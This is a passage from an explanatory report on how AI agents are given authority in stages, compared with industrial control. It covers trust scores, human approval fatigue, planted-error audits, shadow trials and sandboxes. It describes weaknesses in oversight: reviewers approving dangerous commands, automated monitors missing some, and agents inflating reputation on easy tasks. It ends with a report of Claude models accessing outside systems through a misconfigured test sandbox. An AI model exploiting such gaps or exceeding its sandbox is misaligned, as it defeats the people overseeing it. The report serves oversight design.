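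| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In T1, reads receipts and order pages | 60 | 90 | 60 | 65 | 50 | 65.5 | Enters T2 |
| In T2, sends requests that the user approves | 75 | 95 | 70 | 75 | 60 | 75.75 | Stays in T2 |
| In T2, two months later | 85 | 95 | 85 | 85 | 75 | 85.5 | Enters T3 |
| In T3, after the shop redesigns its returns page | 70 | 95 | 60 | 75 | 55 | 71.75 | Stays in T3 |
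| In T3, a week later | 65 | 95 | 55 | 75 | 50 | 68.75 | Drops to T2 |

The second row shows the effect of the 5-point gap: a score of 75.75 is within T3's range but just below the score required to enter it. The agent would need 96 to reach T4, so it could lose at most 4 weighted points across all five measures.

An agent can get a high weighted score despite a dangerous weakness. With 0 for safety and 100 on everything else, it would score 80, enough to enter T3. AWS therefore adds a separate safety floor and demotes any agent that falls below it, whatever its total. It also demotes an agent if the software detects an injected instruction, which is text planted to make the agent do something its user didn't ask for. The post doesn't give a number for the floor, although the protection depends on how high it is set.

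Human rejections show how much. If operators reject 30% of the actions an agent proposes, AWS caps its safety score at 70. Take the refund agent from the third row, and suppose that its accuracy has fallen to 70 as well. Its score is now

0.25·70 + 0.20·70 + 0.20·85 + 0.20·85 + 0.15·75 = 76.75

That is still above the entry threshold for T3. Unless the floor is higher than 70, an agent whose user rejects three in ten of its requests could move to a tier where the user no longer approves them. A company that uses the weights as a starting template, as AWS suggests, should work through cases like this before setting the floor.

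A gateway between the agent and its tools enforces the tiers by checking each call against written rules. In T1, a rule forbids all writing, executing and deleting, and promotion removes that rule. The gateway also leaves forbidden tools off the list the agent sees. Like the local control system in Google's data centres, the gateway does not depend on the agent's cooperation.

AWS describes no human sign-off for promotion. Any change to the agent's prompt, configuration or tools triggers tests in which a single unauthorized tool call blocks the release, but AWS doesn't say that the new version goes back to T1. If it kept its old tier, that tier would rest partly on the behaviour of an earlier version. AWS reports no trial of the pattern, and how much 50 clean actions can prove is a separate statistical question.

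### Scores that fade with disuse

*Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) assigns each agent five separate scores between 0 and 1. A new agent starts at 0.5 on all five. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working paper of the Internet Engineering Task Force that expires in March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it.

| Score | What it measures | Default weight | Half-life |
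| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-assessment | Whether the agent's stated confidence predicts which actions the rules will permit | 0.30 | 60 days |
| Judgment | Whether it asks a person for help at the right moments | 0.25 | 45 days |
| Effectiveness | How often it reaches its goal | 0.20 | 30 days |
| Precision | How rarely it has to undo its own steps | 0.15 | 30 days |
| Adaptability | Whether it changes its approach after a refusal | 0.10 | 45 days |

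The weights produce a summary for human readers, and Sato rules out any automated change in authority based on that summary alone. The system recommends more authority only if all five scores reach their thresholds over at least 20 sessions, none is declining, and the last 30 days contain no strongly negative event, such as a policy violation. A person must then approve the increase, and the company running the system can't switch this requirement off.

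The scores also decay when an agent has nothing to do. After one half-life without new evidence, at least half of the gap between a score and 0.5 must close. Exponential decay would satisfy this:

s(t) = 0.5 + (s₀ − 0.5) · 2^(−t/H)

Here s₀ is the score at the last piece of evidence, t is the number of days since then, and H is the half-life. In Sato's example, a travel-booking agent's judgment score falls from 0.88 to 0.69 after the agent is idle for 45 days. The agent doesn't automatically lose authority, but the system has to flag the decay if someone wants to give the agent more.

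Process plants have good reason to use a similar time limit because their models drift, but that drift also happens while the controller is running. An agent's surroundings can change as easily on a busy day as during a long break, and a time limit that restarts with every new piece of evidence doesn't account for that.

Several of the rules need more work. One forbids raising a score without new evidence, but another lets scores below 0.5 drift back up to 0.5, so an agent with a poor record could improve its score by doing nothing. The precision score falls as an agent takes more compensating actions, which undo or offset earlier ones, and reaches zero when they make up 5% of its steps. An agent that repairs its mistake therefore gets a lower precision score than one that leaves it alone. Sato's figures for the travel agent also don't follow the formula. One compensating action in 47 steps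 should give about 0.57, but the example has 0.90. Sato presents the values as illustrative, and they are not evidence that the scheme works.

Sato's rules for taking authority away are stranger, because a company may let the system apply the mildest reductions automatically, but a person has to approve the more urgent ones. A process plant does the opposite, and its safety instrumented system acts without waiting for approval when the pressure passes the limit. Other parts of Sato's scheme can revoke an agent's session after a violation, but the agent may keep its standing authority until someone responds.

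Human approval also applies only to increases in the agent's general ceiling. Within that ceiling, a company can write rules that open sensitive data to any agent with high enough scores, and access then widens without anyone making a new decision.

### What exactly gets promoted?

Plants grant authority to individual control loops, each with a known sensor and valve. A good record of controlling the liquid level in one column is no reason to automate control of the pressure. AWS and Sato instead grant authority to the whole agent. If an agent's last 50 actions were 48 lookups that went well and two refund requests that went wrong, its accuracy would be 96%. Sato recommends keeping separate records for different kinds of work, which would help.

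Larsen and Moghaddam (2026), in *The Agentic Company OS*, follow Weber and Taneja in attaching authority to a skill. Their four levels come closer to the plant's steps than any of the others:

- Shadow: the agent drafts an action and never carries it out.
- Assist: a person approves each draft before the agent acts on it.
- Autonomous-sampled: the agent acts, and a person checks a sample.
- Full: the agent acts freely, with an audit afterwards.

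One sales agent might have full authority to assess new leads while it stays in shadow mode for negotiating contracts. Only a person can raise a level. Simple rule-based software can lower it after a serious decline, and the language model can't edit the file that stores its level. Larsen and Moghaddam don't specify how an agent's results should otherwise change its level, a gap that Weber and Taneja tried to fill. They also propose judging a rollout mainly by how soon a skill reaches full autonomy, checked against how often it gets worse or has to go back. The main measure rewards haste, and it would count Evonik's advisory system as a failure despite its steam savings.

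A skill is still less clearly bounded than a control loop. An agent permitted to request refunds could use the same browser and inbox for many other tasks, so approving it only for refunds does not restrict it unless the surrounding software also limits its tools.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) requires authorization for each individual action. A person sets a ceiling on the agent's authority. Below that ceiling, software uses the evidence that currently applies to set an envelope of permitted actions, amounts and conditions, and it checks each action against the envelope just before the action takes effect. If the evidence for a trading agent comes from calm markets, it no longer applies when the market becomes volatile, so the envelope shrinks even though the agent hasn't changed. The envelope has a version number, and an order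 that the software approved and queued under version 41 fails the check if version 42 is in force by the time the order reaches the broker.

This is the nearest thing in these proposals to an operating envelope, because it ties permission to the conditions in which the agent was tested. It also requires knowing which conditions matter. For a distillation column, engineers can name pressure, temperature and feed. For an agent that handles a person's email, it is hard to name the equivalent of a volatile market. Shajari tested the software on trading scenarios with a simulated broker, where it rejected outdated orders as intended. The tests covered only trading, and Shajari doesn't claim they show that the method prevents harm in other domains.

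| Case | What receives authority | How it widens | How it narrows | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yokkaichi column | Two valves | The companies decide | Staff stop the AI, and interlocks block single actions | A 35-day run, then routine use |
| Zheng and colleagues | One deployed system | Reviewers decide | Reviewers decide | Two deployments without measured results |
| AWS | The whole agent | Automatically, by score | Automatically | No reported trial |
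| Sato | The whole agent | A person approves | A person approves, except in mild cases | An illustrative example |
| Weber and Taneja | One skill | A person approves after the gate | Automatically | A pilot of output quality |
| Larsen and Moghaddam | One skill | A person decides | A person or simple software | None |
| Shajari | Each action | New evidence, up to a ceiling | Evidence stops applying | Simulated trading |

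Agents that hire other agents complicate the choice of unit further. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, considers markets in which agents pass tasks along a chain. An agent with a weak reputation would face mandatory oversight and caps on the value of its transactions, while one with a strong reputation would work with little intervention. The paper points out that an agent could build its reputation by accepting only easy, low-risk tasks. A plant controller can't do this because it has to deal with whatever arrives in the feed.

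Tomašev and colleagues therefore don't rely on reputation alone. For routine, reversible work, an agent may hold standing permissions. In areas such as healthcare, it would get access only for the task at hand and, where appropriate, only after a person approves. An agent that delegates part of a task may hand over only the permissions that part needs. If an agent's reputation suddenly drops, the system cancels its active permissions along the whole delegation chain. The proposal is a framework for designing such markets and includes no thresholds or trials.

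### Should the top level exist?

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that developers should not build agents with the highest level of autonomy. They rank agents by how much the model controls what a program does. At the lowest level, the model only produces text. At successively higher levels, it chooses between paths in the program, then picks tools and their inputs, then decides which step comes next and when to stop. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) also opposes full autonomy.

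They base their case on a review of the benefits and risks of agents at each level. Some benefits grow with autonomy, since an agent that needs less guidance can help with more. But errors compound over many steps, and an outsider who hijacks an agent can use it to leak confidential information, which enables further attacks. People who trust an unsafe system too much add to the damage. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that risk rises as users give up more control, and prefer semi-autonomous systems that keep some human control.

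A steadily rising risk doesn't by itself show where to stop. It counts against moving from L2 to L3 as much as against moving from L4 to L5, and the benefits might outweigh it at each step. The top level is different because, the paper claims, an agent with complete freedom to write and run code could override human control, after which nobody could move it back to a lower level.

Much then depends on how the top level is defined, and the paper defines it in two ways. In the text, a fully autonomous agent can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". The table of levels omits the constraints and puts any model that creates and executes new code at the top. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent had a terminal, so it was already at the top by the table's definition in July 2025, but not by the text's, as long as the limits on its network access held. The text's definition is better, because a program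 that an agent writes inside a sealed sandbox doesn't threaten anyone's control. However, it makes an agent's level depend on how good the sandbox is.

Feng and colleagues keep L5 on their ladder, but they grant that its risks may outweigh its benefits in most cases. Their exceptions are closed environments, where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world, and tasks so complex that a user who steps in would make the result worse. Only the exception for closed environments is compatible with what Mitchell and colleagues say in their text. The exception for complex tasks is also the weaker argument, because a user who can't improve a report may still need to stop the agent from emailing it to the wrong people. Zheng and colleagues also keep a top level, but they expect most real applications to stay between A1 and A3.

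Experience in plants supports going as far as L4 for narrow tasks, but provides no precedent for L5. Operators in Google's data centres and in refineries stopped approving each action but kept the means to intervene, while at L5 a user can only switch everything off.

Larsen and Moghaddam's highest level stays within that boundary. Even a skill with full authority needs a person's approval for legal commitments, hiring decisions and refunds above a set amount, however good its record is.

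## Does human approval of each action work as a step towards autonomy?

In a staged rollout, human approval should stop bad actions before they take effect and produce a record that helps people decide whether the agent can go on without approval. In Yokkaichi, the operators who typed in the controller's valve values could do both, because there were only two valves and they already knew how to set them. But an AI agent may propose dozens of different actions in an hour, often in a form its user can't easily read.

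The best data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing software. Until August 2026, it asked the user by default before running a command or changing a file. The results are poor on both counts.

### How approval wears out

Sometimes approving the actions takes more effort than the agent saves. Google's operators found this with the cooling recommendations, and programmers now make the same complaint. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. One interviewee said that an agent that needed a click every 10 seconds saved little time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, because otherwise they would have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

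Other people keep approving actions but stop checking them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. These answers probably overstate how carefully people check. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later reported 97%.

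Most of those prompts presumably deserved a yes. To test whether people refuse when they should, Anthropic had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving the command did no damage. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have taken less care than usual. Anthropic also published the result to justify replacing manual approval. Even so, 13.6% is very low for commands chosen to look dangerous.

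Many users switch approval off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic suggests that they had moved from approving actions to watching the work and stepping in. That is plausible, but users most often interrupted to supply missing context or a correction, and sometimes because Claude was slow. The interruption rate also doesn't show how many harmful actions users missed.

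Even an attentive user may not have enough information to judge an action. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it allows whatever the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the necessary information may lie outside the action. An email with an attachment may look harmless even if the agent copied salary data into the attachment ten steps earlier.

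A clearer display gives reviewers only limited help. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

### What a low rejection rate means

Suppose that a share e of an agent's proposals are wrong. The reviewer rejects a share d of the wrong ones and, by mistake, a share f of the good ones. The rejection rate is then

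r = e·d + (1 − e)·f

If the reviewer never rejects a good proposal, a 3% rejection rate could mean that the agent is wrong 3% of the time and the reviewer catches every error, or that the agent is wrong 30% of the time and the reviewer catches one error in ten.

A reviewer who gets tired can therefore make an agent appear to improve. Suppose an agent's error rate stays at 10% while the share of errors its reviewer catches falls from 17% to 5%, as it did among Anthropic's testers. The reviewer then goes from rejecting 1.7% of the agent's actions to rejecting 0.5%. That agent could meet both of Weber and Taneja's conditions on the correction rate without having improved.

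Reviewers do respond to some mistakes. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant answered 20 questions about sharing data, and in five of them the assistant also asked for data that the task didn't need. For the correct requests, 17.2% of participants never chose "always share", compared with 25.6% for the requests that included unneeded data.

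The study compares responses to correct requests and requests with mistakes, not the same people before and after an error, so it can't show that people become warier after an agent makes a mistake. There were also three times as many correct requests, which gave participants more chances to choose "always share". The refusal figures are better evidence that people are warier of requests with mistakes, because 78.8% of participants chose "never share" at least once on those requests, compared with 68.0% on the correct ones, even though there were fewer requests with mistakes.

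In the same study, this caution usually failed when participants wrongly believed that a piece of data was necessary, and they shared it 78% of the time. A reviewer who misunderstands the task in the same way as the agent will approve its mistake, even after reading the prompt carefully.

### Planting errors with known answers

A company can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by mixing in proposals that it knows to be wrong. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes this for people who review the work of AI agents, and cites two precedents. The US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto the X-ray feeds of airport screeners. Clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the assessor knows but they don't.

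Suppose an agent drafts 200 refund requests for a company's purchasing department. The reviewer rejects 12, and a second check confirms that all 12 were wrong, which gives an apparent error rate of 6%. The company has also planted 10 bad requests, which its software would never send, and the reviewer caught 6 of them. If the reviewer catches real errors at the same rate, the 12 rejections are 60% of the total:

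12 / 0.6 = 20 errors, or 10% of the 200 requests

About eight bad requests went out with the reviewer's approval.

Ten planted cases give only a rough estimate. If a reviewer catches 6 of 10, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate is about 26% to 88%, so the agent's error rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 23%. Catching 60 of 100 would narrow the range for the error rate to about 9% to 12%. But at ten planted cases for every 200 real ones, collecting 100 would take 2,000 real requests. One person with a personal agent won't make that many, so the developer would have to pool results from many users or pay reviewers.

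The company should also plant good requests, because a reviewer can catch more errors simply by rejecting more of everything. In a numerical model by Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, allowing false alarms to rise from 5% to 20% raises detection from 21.5% to 50.6% without any gain in skill. If nobody had confirmed the 12 rejections, and the reviewer rejected 2% of good requests, the estimate would be

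e = (r − f) / (d − f) = (0.06 − 0.02) / (0.60 − 0.02) ≈ 6.9%

The share of planted errors that reviewers catch also depends on how obvious the errors are. In *EduPanel* (2026), researchers deliberately made some of an AI's ratings of teaching videos wrong and had experts check the ratings. The experts caught 29% of the errors when the rating was off by two points and 55% when it was off by four. A company that plants errors more obvious than its agent's real ones will overestimate how many real errors its reviewers catch, and so underestimate its agent's error rate.

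Pistillo and colleagues warn that people who suspect a test behave differently, so such tests plausibly also overstate how many errors reviewers catch in normal work. Planting many errors may make reviewers more vigilant too, by making errors more common. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) found that an AI reviewer checked more when researchers told it the error rate was higher. One model is weak evidence about people, but the same effect in people would be unsurprising.

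Planted cases are most useful when the company repeats them, because they make a trend in rejections readable. In this invented example, the reviewer rejects no good proposals:

| Period | Proposals rejected | Planted errors caught | Estimated error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First month | 6% | 60% | 10% |
| Later, if the agent has improved | 3% | 60% | 5% |
| Later, if the reviewer has tired | 3% | 30% | 10% |

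Panigrahi (2026), in *The Real Constraint on Agentic AI Is the Control Logic Around It*, recommends tracking two other trends on the factory floor: how often the agent passes a case to a person, and how long that person takes to resolve it. Panigrahi, whose company sells software to manufacturers, takes a flat escalation rate as a warning that the agent isn't learning to tell routine cases from unusual ones, but it may also mean that the mix of work hasn't changed. Decision times are easier to interpret when they are very short, because someone who approves a long command in half a second can't have read it.

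### Asking less often

If people tire of prompts, a system could ask only about actions that matter. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. It blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. In February 2026, Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of its agents' tool calls were irreversible, so asking about those alone would mean one prompt in every 125 calls. But Claude classified the calls, and a reversible action can still do harm, for instance by making private data public for an hour.

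*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether fewer prompts lead to better decisions. The 113 participants, none from the software industry, supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group reviewed every action and blocked 59.6% of the overreach. For another group, a model allowed eight harmless actions and left the other ten, including all seven that overreached, to the participant. That group blocked 53.9% of the overreach.

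So almost halving the prompts didn't help. But the study took participants about 11 minutes, which is too short to learn much about fatigue from. Some approvals may also have been deliberate. In the group asked to approve every action, 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would want it to do.

A third group, which wrote standing rules beforehand, did worst. After statistical adjustment, it blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than the first group. Its members had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so most decisions came back to them, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw.

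People seem to take more care over a plan than over a single command. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. A plan gives them more to disagree with, including matters of taste, so the gap doesn't directly measure how careful they are. Approving a plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Another way to reduce the reviewing load is to approve actions inside a sandbox automatically, which cut prompts by 84%, according to an Anthropic figure cited in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026).

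In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default on several subscription plans. A separate model now checks actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It stopped 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment with the paid testers but, as the software developer Simon Willison pointed out, missed the other 11%.

Anthropic's tests support replacing approval prompts with an automated reviewer, but this change reverses the usual order of a staged rollout. Claude Code's users stopped approving each action largely because they weren't checking, whereas a plant would normally drop operator approval only after the advisory stage had produced a convincing record. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that commercial agents often offer only constant prompts or an automated reviewer that users have little control over.

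### What approval still adds

Approval stops some harm. Yan's participants blocked more than half of the overreach, which is worthwhile for a user with no other safeguard. Approval adds much less when a good automatic check is already in place. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers refused only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring approval as well would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943 out of 1,053. A person who saw only a few doubtful cases might do better, but the experiment didn't test that.

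Rejections also provide labelled examples of mistakes. Anthropic built a test set for auto mode from 52 real actions that employees had denied or that someone had flagged afterwards. In that earlier evaluation, auto mode missed 17% of them. The later flags are important because a test set built only from rejections would leave out mistakes that reviewers overlook. Approvals are less useful as labels. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approval as a stable preference, since it may only reflect fatigue. They also recommend letting users say whether they are rejecting one action or the whole approach, which would make each correction more informative.

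Approval also helps assign responsibility by identifying who allowed an action, which matters when money or a legal commitment is involved. But it doesn't show that the person could judge the proposal. Gan and Gan note that the EU's AI Act requires organisations using high-risk systems to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people whose AI agent had covertly been told to favour one option chose that option 86% of the time. Holding those people responsible would mean blaming them for choices they had little control over.

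These benefits don't require a prompt for every action. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people need to supervise agents during the work, because reviewing the output afterwards misses errors and some errors can't be undone. Asking people to approve a few consequential steps and letting them interrupt the agent would meet much of that need.

### When the advisory stage should end

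In a plant, the advisory stage exists to answer questions set in advance, as it did for the Yokkaichi team. Ford (2026), in the Honeywell article *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, calls advisory applications a proving ground where operators can see whether recommendations reflect the real process. The Ruwais pilot went beyond advice, since Ford writes that the agent there corrected abnormal situations itself. However, the article gives no criteria for when an advisory stage has proved enough.

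A company deploying an agent should write down those criteria before the first approval prompt. The purchasing department might run the stage for 2,000 requests, including 100 planted errors and 100 planted good requests. If the reviewers catch at least 80% of the planted errors and the corrected error rate is below an agreed limit, the agent can start sending small requests on its own. If the error rate is too high, the agent goes back to shadow mode. If the reviewers miss too many planted errors, their approvals don't count as evidence for promotion, and the company needs to give them fewer prompts or better information before trying again. Without an agreed end, users are likely to end the stage themselves by clicking "don't ask again".

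## What can a trial without authority show?

An agent in shadow mode can't do any damage, because nothing it proposes takes effect. The log of a shadow trial contains the agent's proposals, the old system's actions and what happened after those actions. Where the two systems disagree, the agent's choice was never carried out, so its result is unknown.

Suppose the tray temperature on the distillation column drops to 94 °C. The operator opens the steam valve to 40%, and the temperature returns to 95 °C. The controller in shadow mode had computed 50%. An engineer can't tell from the log whether 50% would have given purer toluene or flooded the trays with liquid. A longer trial won't record this counterfactual either, because only the operator's actions take effect.

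The controller is also never tested on the effects of its own decisions, because the temperatures it reads result from the operator's valve positions. A controller that would slowly drive the column into trouble can look sensible at every step while the operator keeps the column out of trouble.

### When an old log is enough

Engineers can sometimes estimate a new controller's results from old records alone. For this to work, the old controller must have taken each of the new one's actions at least some of the time, in the same circumstances. With π(u|x) again as the new controller's probability of taking action u in state x, and π_β(u|x) as the old one's, the condition is

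if π(u|x) > 0, then π_β(u|x) > 0

When it holds, engineers can reweight the log. For n separate decisions, each with a result R such as the steam used, the estimate is

estimate = (1/n) · Σ [π(uᵢ|xᵢ) / π_β(uᵢ|xᵢ)] · Rᵢ

The ratio in brackets is the importance weight. Over a run of several decisions, the weights multiply to give the product w from the survey by Bloor and colleagues.

Suppose the log contains 100 occasions when the tray was at 94 °C. The operators set the valve to 40% on 80 of them and to 45% on the other 20.

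| New controller's choice at 94 °C | Weight on the 40% records | Weight on the 45% records | Basis of the estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 40% | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 0 | 80 records |
| Always 45% | 0 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 20 records |
| Each half the time | 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 | 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 | All 100 records |
| Always 50% | 0 | 0 | None |

In the last row, the weight for a 50% setting would be 1/0, which is undefined. Software that applies the formula may not report an error, because no record has a 50% setting and so it never performs the division. It gives every record a weight of zero and returns an estimate of zero. If R is steam consumption, the untested setting appears to use no steam.

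Even when the condition holds, a log can contain too few runs. If the new controller would choose 45% at 12 steps in a row, and the operators chose it one time in five, then a matching run has a weight of 5¹², or about 244 million. A log would need hundreds of millions of runs to be likely to include a match. The operators may also have chosen 45% for reasons nobody wrote down, such as an unusual noise from the boiler. In that case, the 20 records describe a column in a different state, and the weights can't correct for it.

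Most plant controllers act too consistently to meet the condition. The alternative is to fit a model to the log and use it to predict what an untried action would do. The model will always produce a prediction, but it is hard to tell whether the logged data support it.

### A cooling model that ignored its own actions

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, when DeepMind and Google tried a learned controller with Trane, which supplies building management systems. One site was a plant that cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other was a single building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

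Both sites used chillers, large refrigeration machines that cool water circulated through the buildings. A controller with fixed, hand-written rules decided which machines to run and at what setpoints. The learned controller was developed from the one in Google's data centres and chose its actions in much the same way. It set 12 values, including the water temperature for each of three chillers, the flow through a pump, and the number of cooling towers in use. For each decision, it compared up to 100,000 combinations of these values by their predicted energy use over the next 15 minutes.

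It also had to respect 59 constraints on its actions and 24 on the plant's measurements. Software can check an action constraint, such as a cap on a setpoint, before the action is taken. Checking a measurement constraint in advance, such as keeping the supply water at or below 45 °F (about 7 °C), requires predicting the measurement.

The building managers could easily tell whether a situation broke a limit, but they had never had to list all the limits in advance. The first lists sometimes contradicted themselves and left the new controller with no permitted action. The team also compared the new controller's decisions with those of the old rule-based one. Several times the old controller had taken an action that the new one would have chosen but wasn't allowed to, so the team relaxed the constraint. This kind of comparison doesn't require giving the new controller any authority, and it is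 one of the better uses of a shadow trial.

Learning from the old log was harder. The team had no accurate simulator and less than a year of records, and the old controller had kept many of its settings the same throughout. Neural networks trained on these records learned to predict energy use from the state of the plant, and often ignored the actions completely. Their predictions were still accurate on the log, because the actions in it hardly varied.

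Such a model is useless for control because the controller chooses between actions by comparing their predicted energy use, and this model would predict nearly the same figure for all of them. An engineer who checked only the model's accuracy against the old records would have approved it.

Luo and colleagues found the fault with sensitivity tests. They changed one action in the model's input for a recorded moment, kept everything else the same, and compared the change in the prediction with the change they expected. For example, two chillers use more energy than one when the cooling load is about 200 tons (700 kW), but less when it is 800 tons. A model that predicts no difference in either case has not learned how the number of running chillers affects energy use.

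The team worked out a few dozen such relationships from expert knowledge and careful analysis of the records. They then combined the errors into one score:

score = average of |predicted change − expected change| / typical size of the change

This score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. To improve the score, the team cut the model's input measurements from 176 to 50 and chose separate inputs for different predictions. Some of these changes made the model's predictions on the log less accurate, but the team accepted this to get a model that responded correctly to its actions.

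Sensitivity tests are probably the most informative check before a controller has authority, but they can only test relationships someone already knows about. Some of those relationships still couldn't be learned from the old controller's log. The model kept getting the effect of the condenser-water pumps wrong, although the pumps use a lot of power. The team then discarded the old controller's records, and the model learned the effects of its actions only from data collected while the learned controller had authority. There was about a tenth as much of this data, but it covered a much wider range of actions, partly because the controller deliberately tried promising actions it was uncertain about 5% of the time.

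### Three months of alternating days

The team also couldn't measure the savings without giving the controller authority. For three months at each site, the two controllers mostly alternated days. A comparison with last year's bills would have mixed up the controller's effect with those of weather and occupancy, which energy use depends on heavily. The team dropped the first two hours after each handover from the analysis, so that one controller's effects wouldn't count towards the other's results. It then grouped the remaining hours by outside temperature and cooling load, compared the controllers only within each group, and weighted each group by the time spent in it.

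The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. It met the constraints on the plant's measurements about as often as the old controller did.

Only one controller was in charge on any given day, so the trial never directly observed how the other would have performed that day. But unlike the old log, it recorded both controllers' actions under similar conditions, which makes it considerably better evidence than Google's earlier before-and-after comparison. Trane had also tuned the old controller before the trial, which made it harder to beat.

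The result has limits. The tests ran in the months between warm and cool weather, and the savings were larger when it was cool and the load was low, so they might be smaller in a hot summer. The team retrained the model daily and fixed software during the trial, so the percentages describe a series of versions. Alternating days also can't measure effects that build up over weeks, such as how evenly the chillers wear, which depends on the order in which they switch on and off. The team did not give the controller authority over that order.

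### How quickly an agent leaves the log

A purchasing department could test its refund agent against a log of how an employee handled past cases. Suppose the employee searched the inbox, opened a receipt, read the shop's policy and wrote a request. If the agent would have run another search instead of opening the receipt, the log doesn't contain the results, and the comparison stops there.

This happens sooner than a high match rate suggests. If the agent matches each logged action with probability 95%, and the steps are independent, the chance that it matches all 20 steps of a task is

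0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

So it stays on the logged path in about 36% of cases. On average, it matches about 12 steps before the task ends or it departs from the log. Longer tasks are much worse:

| Chance of matching each step | Stays on the log for 20 steps | Stays on the log for 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 61% |

In practice the steps won't be independent. An agent probably departs from the log more often on difficult cases, so more of the easy ones would match to the end than the table suggests. That would raise the department's figures without improving its evidence, because most of the completed comparisons would be of easy cases.

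A match is also harder to define for an agent than for a valve. An engineer can measure the difference between valve positions of 40% and 41%. Two emails can make the same request in entirely different words, while adding "not" to one of them can reverse its meaning. An agent that departs from the log may also have found a shorter way to do the job, so someone has to judge whether the proposed step was reasonable. People who do this all day get worse at it, as Anthropic's testers did with approval prompts.

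The department can compare the agent with the employee at every step by returning it to the employee's sequence after each answer. It gives the agent the employee's first three steps, asks for the fourth, discards the answer, then gives it the employee's first four steps and asks for the fifth. A plant's shadow trial works the same way, since each new measurement comes from a process that somebody else is running. The department's trial also has the same weakness. The agent never has to continue after its own search returns the wrong receipt, so the trial can't show whether it would notice the error or write to the wrong shop.

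### What simulated tools and sandboxes add

A trial can show how an agent deals with its own mistakes only if the agent's tools respond to what it does. One option is a sandbox, an isolated copy of real software. If the agent deletes a file there, the file is gone for all later steps. Another option is a set of simulated tools, where a program or a second language model makes up a plausible result for each call. Simulated tools behave less like the real ones, but they can stand in for things that nobody can copy.

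The refund agent would need both. The department can copy its own inbox and run a private mail server, so searches and drafts would behave as they do in real use. But someone has to invent the replies from the shop's staff, who might ask for a photograph of the damage, lose patience or close the account. A sandbox therefore works best for software that a company controls and is weakest where an agent's actions reach other people, which is also where many of the serious mistakes would happen.

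Engineers can check a simulated column against measurements from the real one. The department could check its simulated shop against old correspondence, but only for the kinds of request that employees have already sent. If the agent tries a new argument, the department has no real reply to compare with the simulated one, which is the same problem as with the valve at 50%.

A sandbox must also be closed, and companies can wrongly believe that theirs is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. The scan missed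 some test runs that also had internet access, including one from January 2026 that contained the fourth case. Anthropic found that case only after it came across the missed runs in August. A trial that was supposed to have no authority therefore had some, and this went unnoticed for months. Before such a trial, a company should try to reach the outside world from inside the sandbox rather than rely on the settings.

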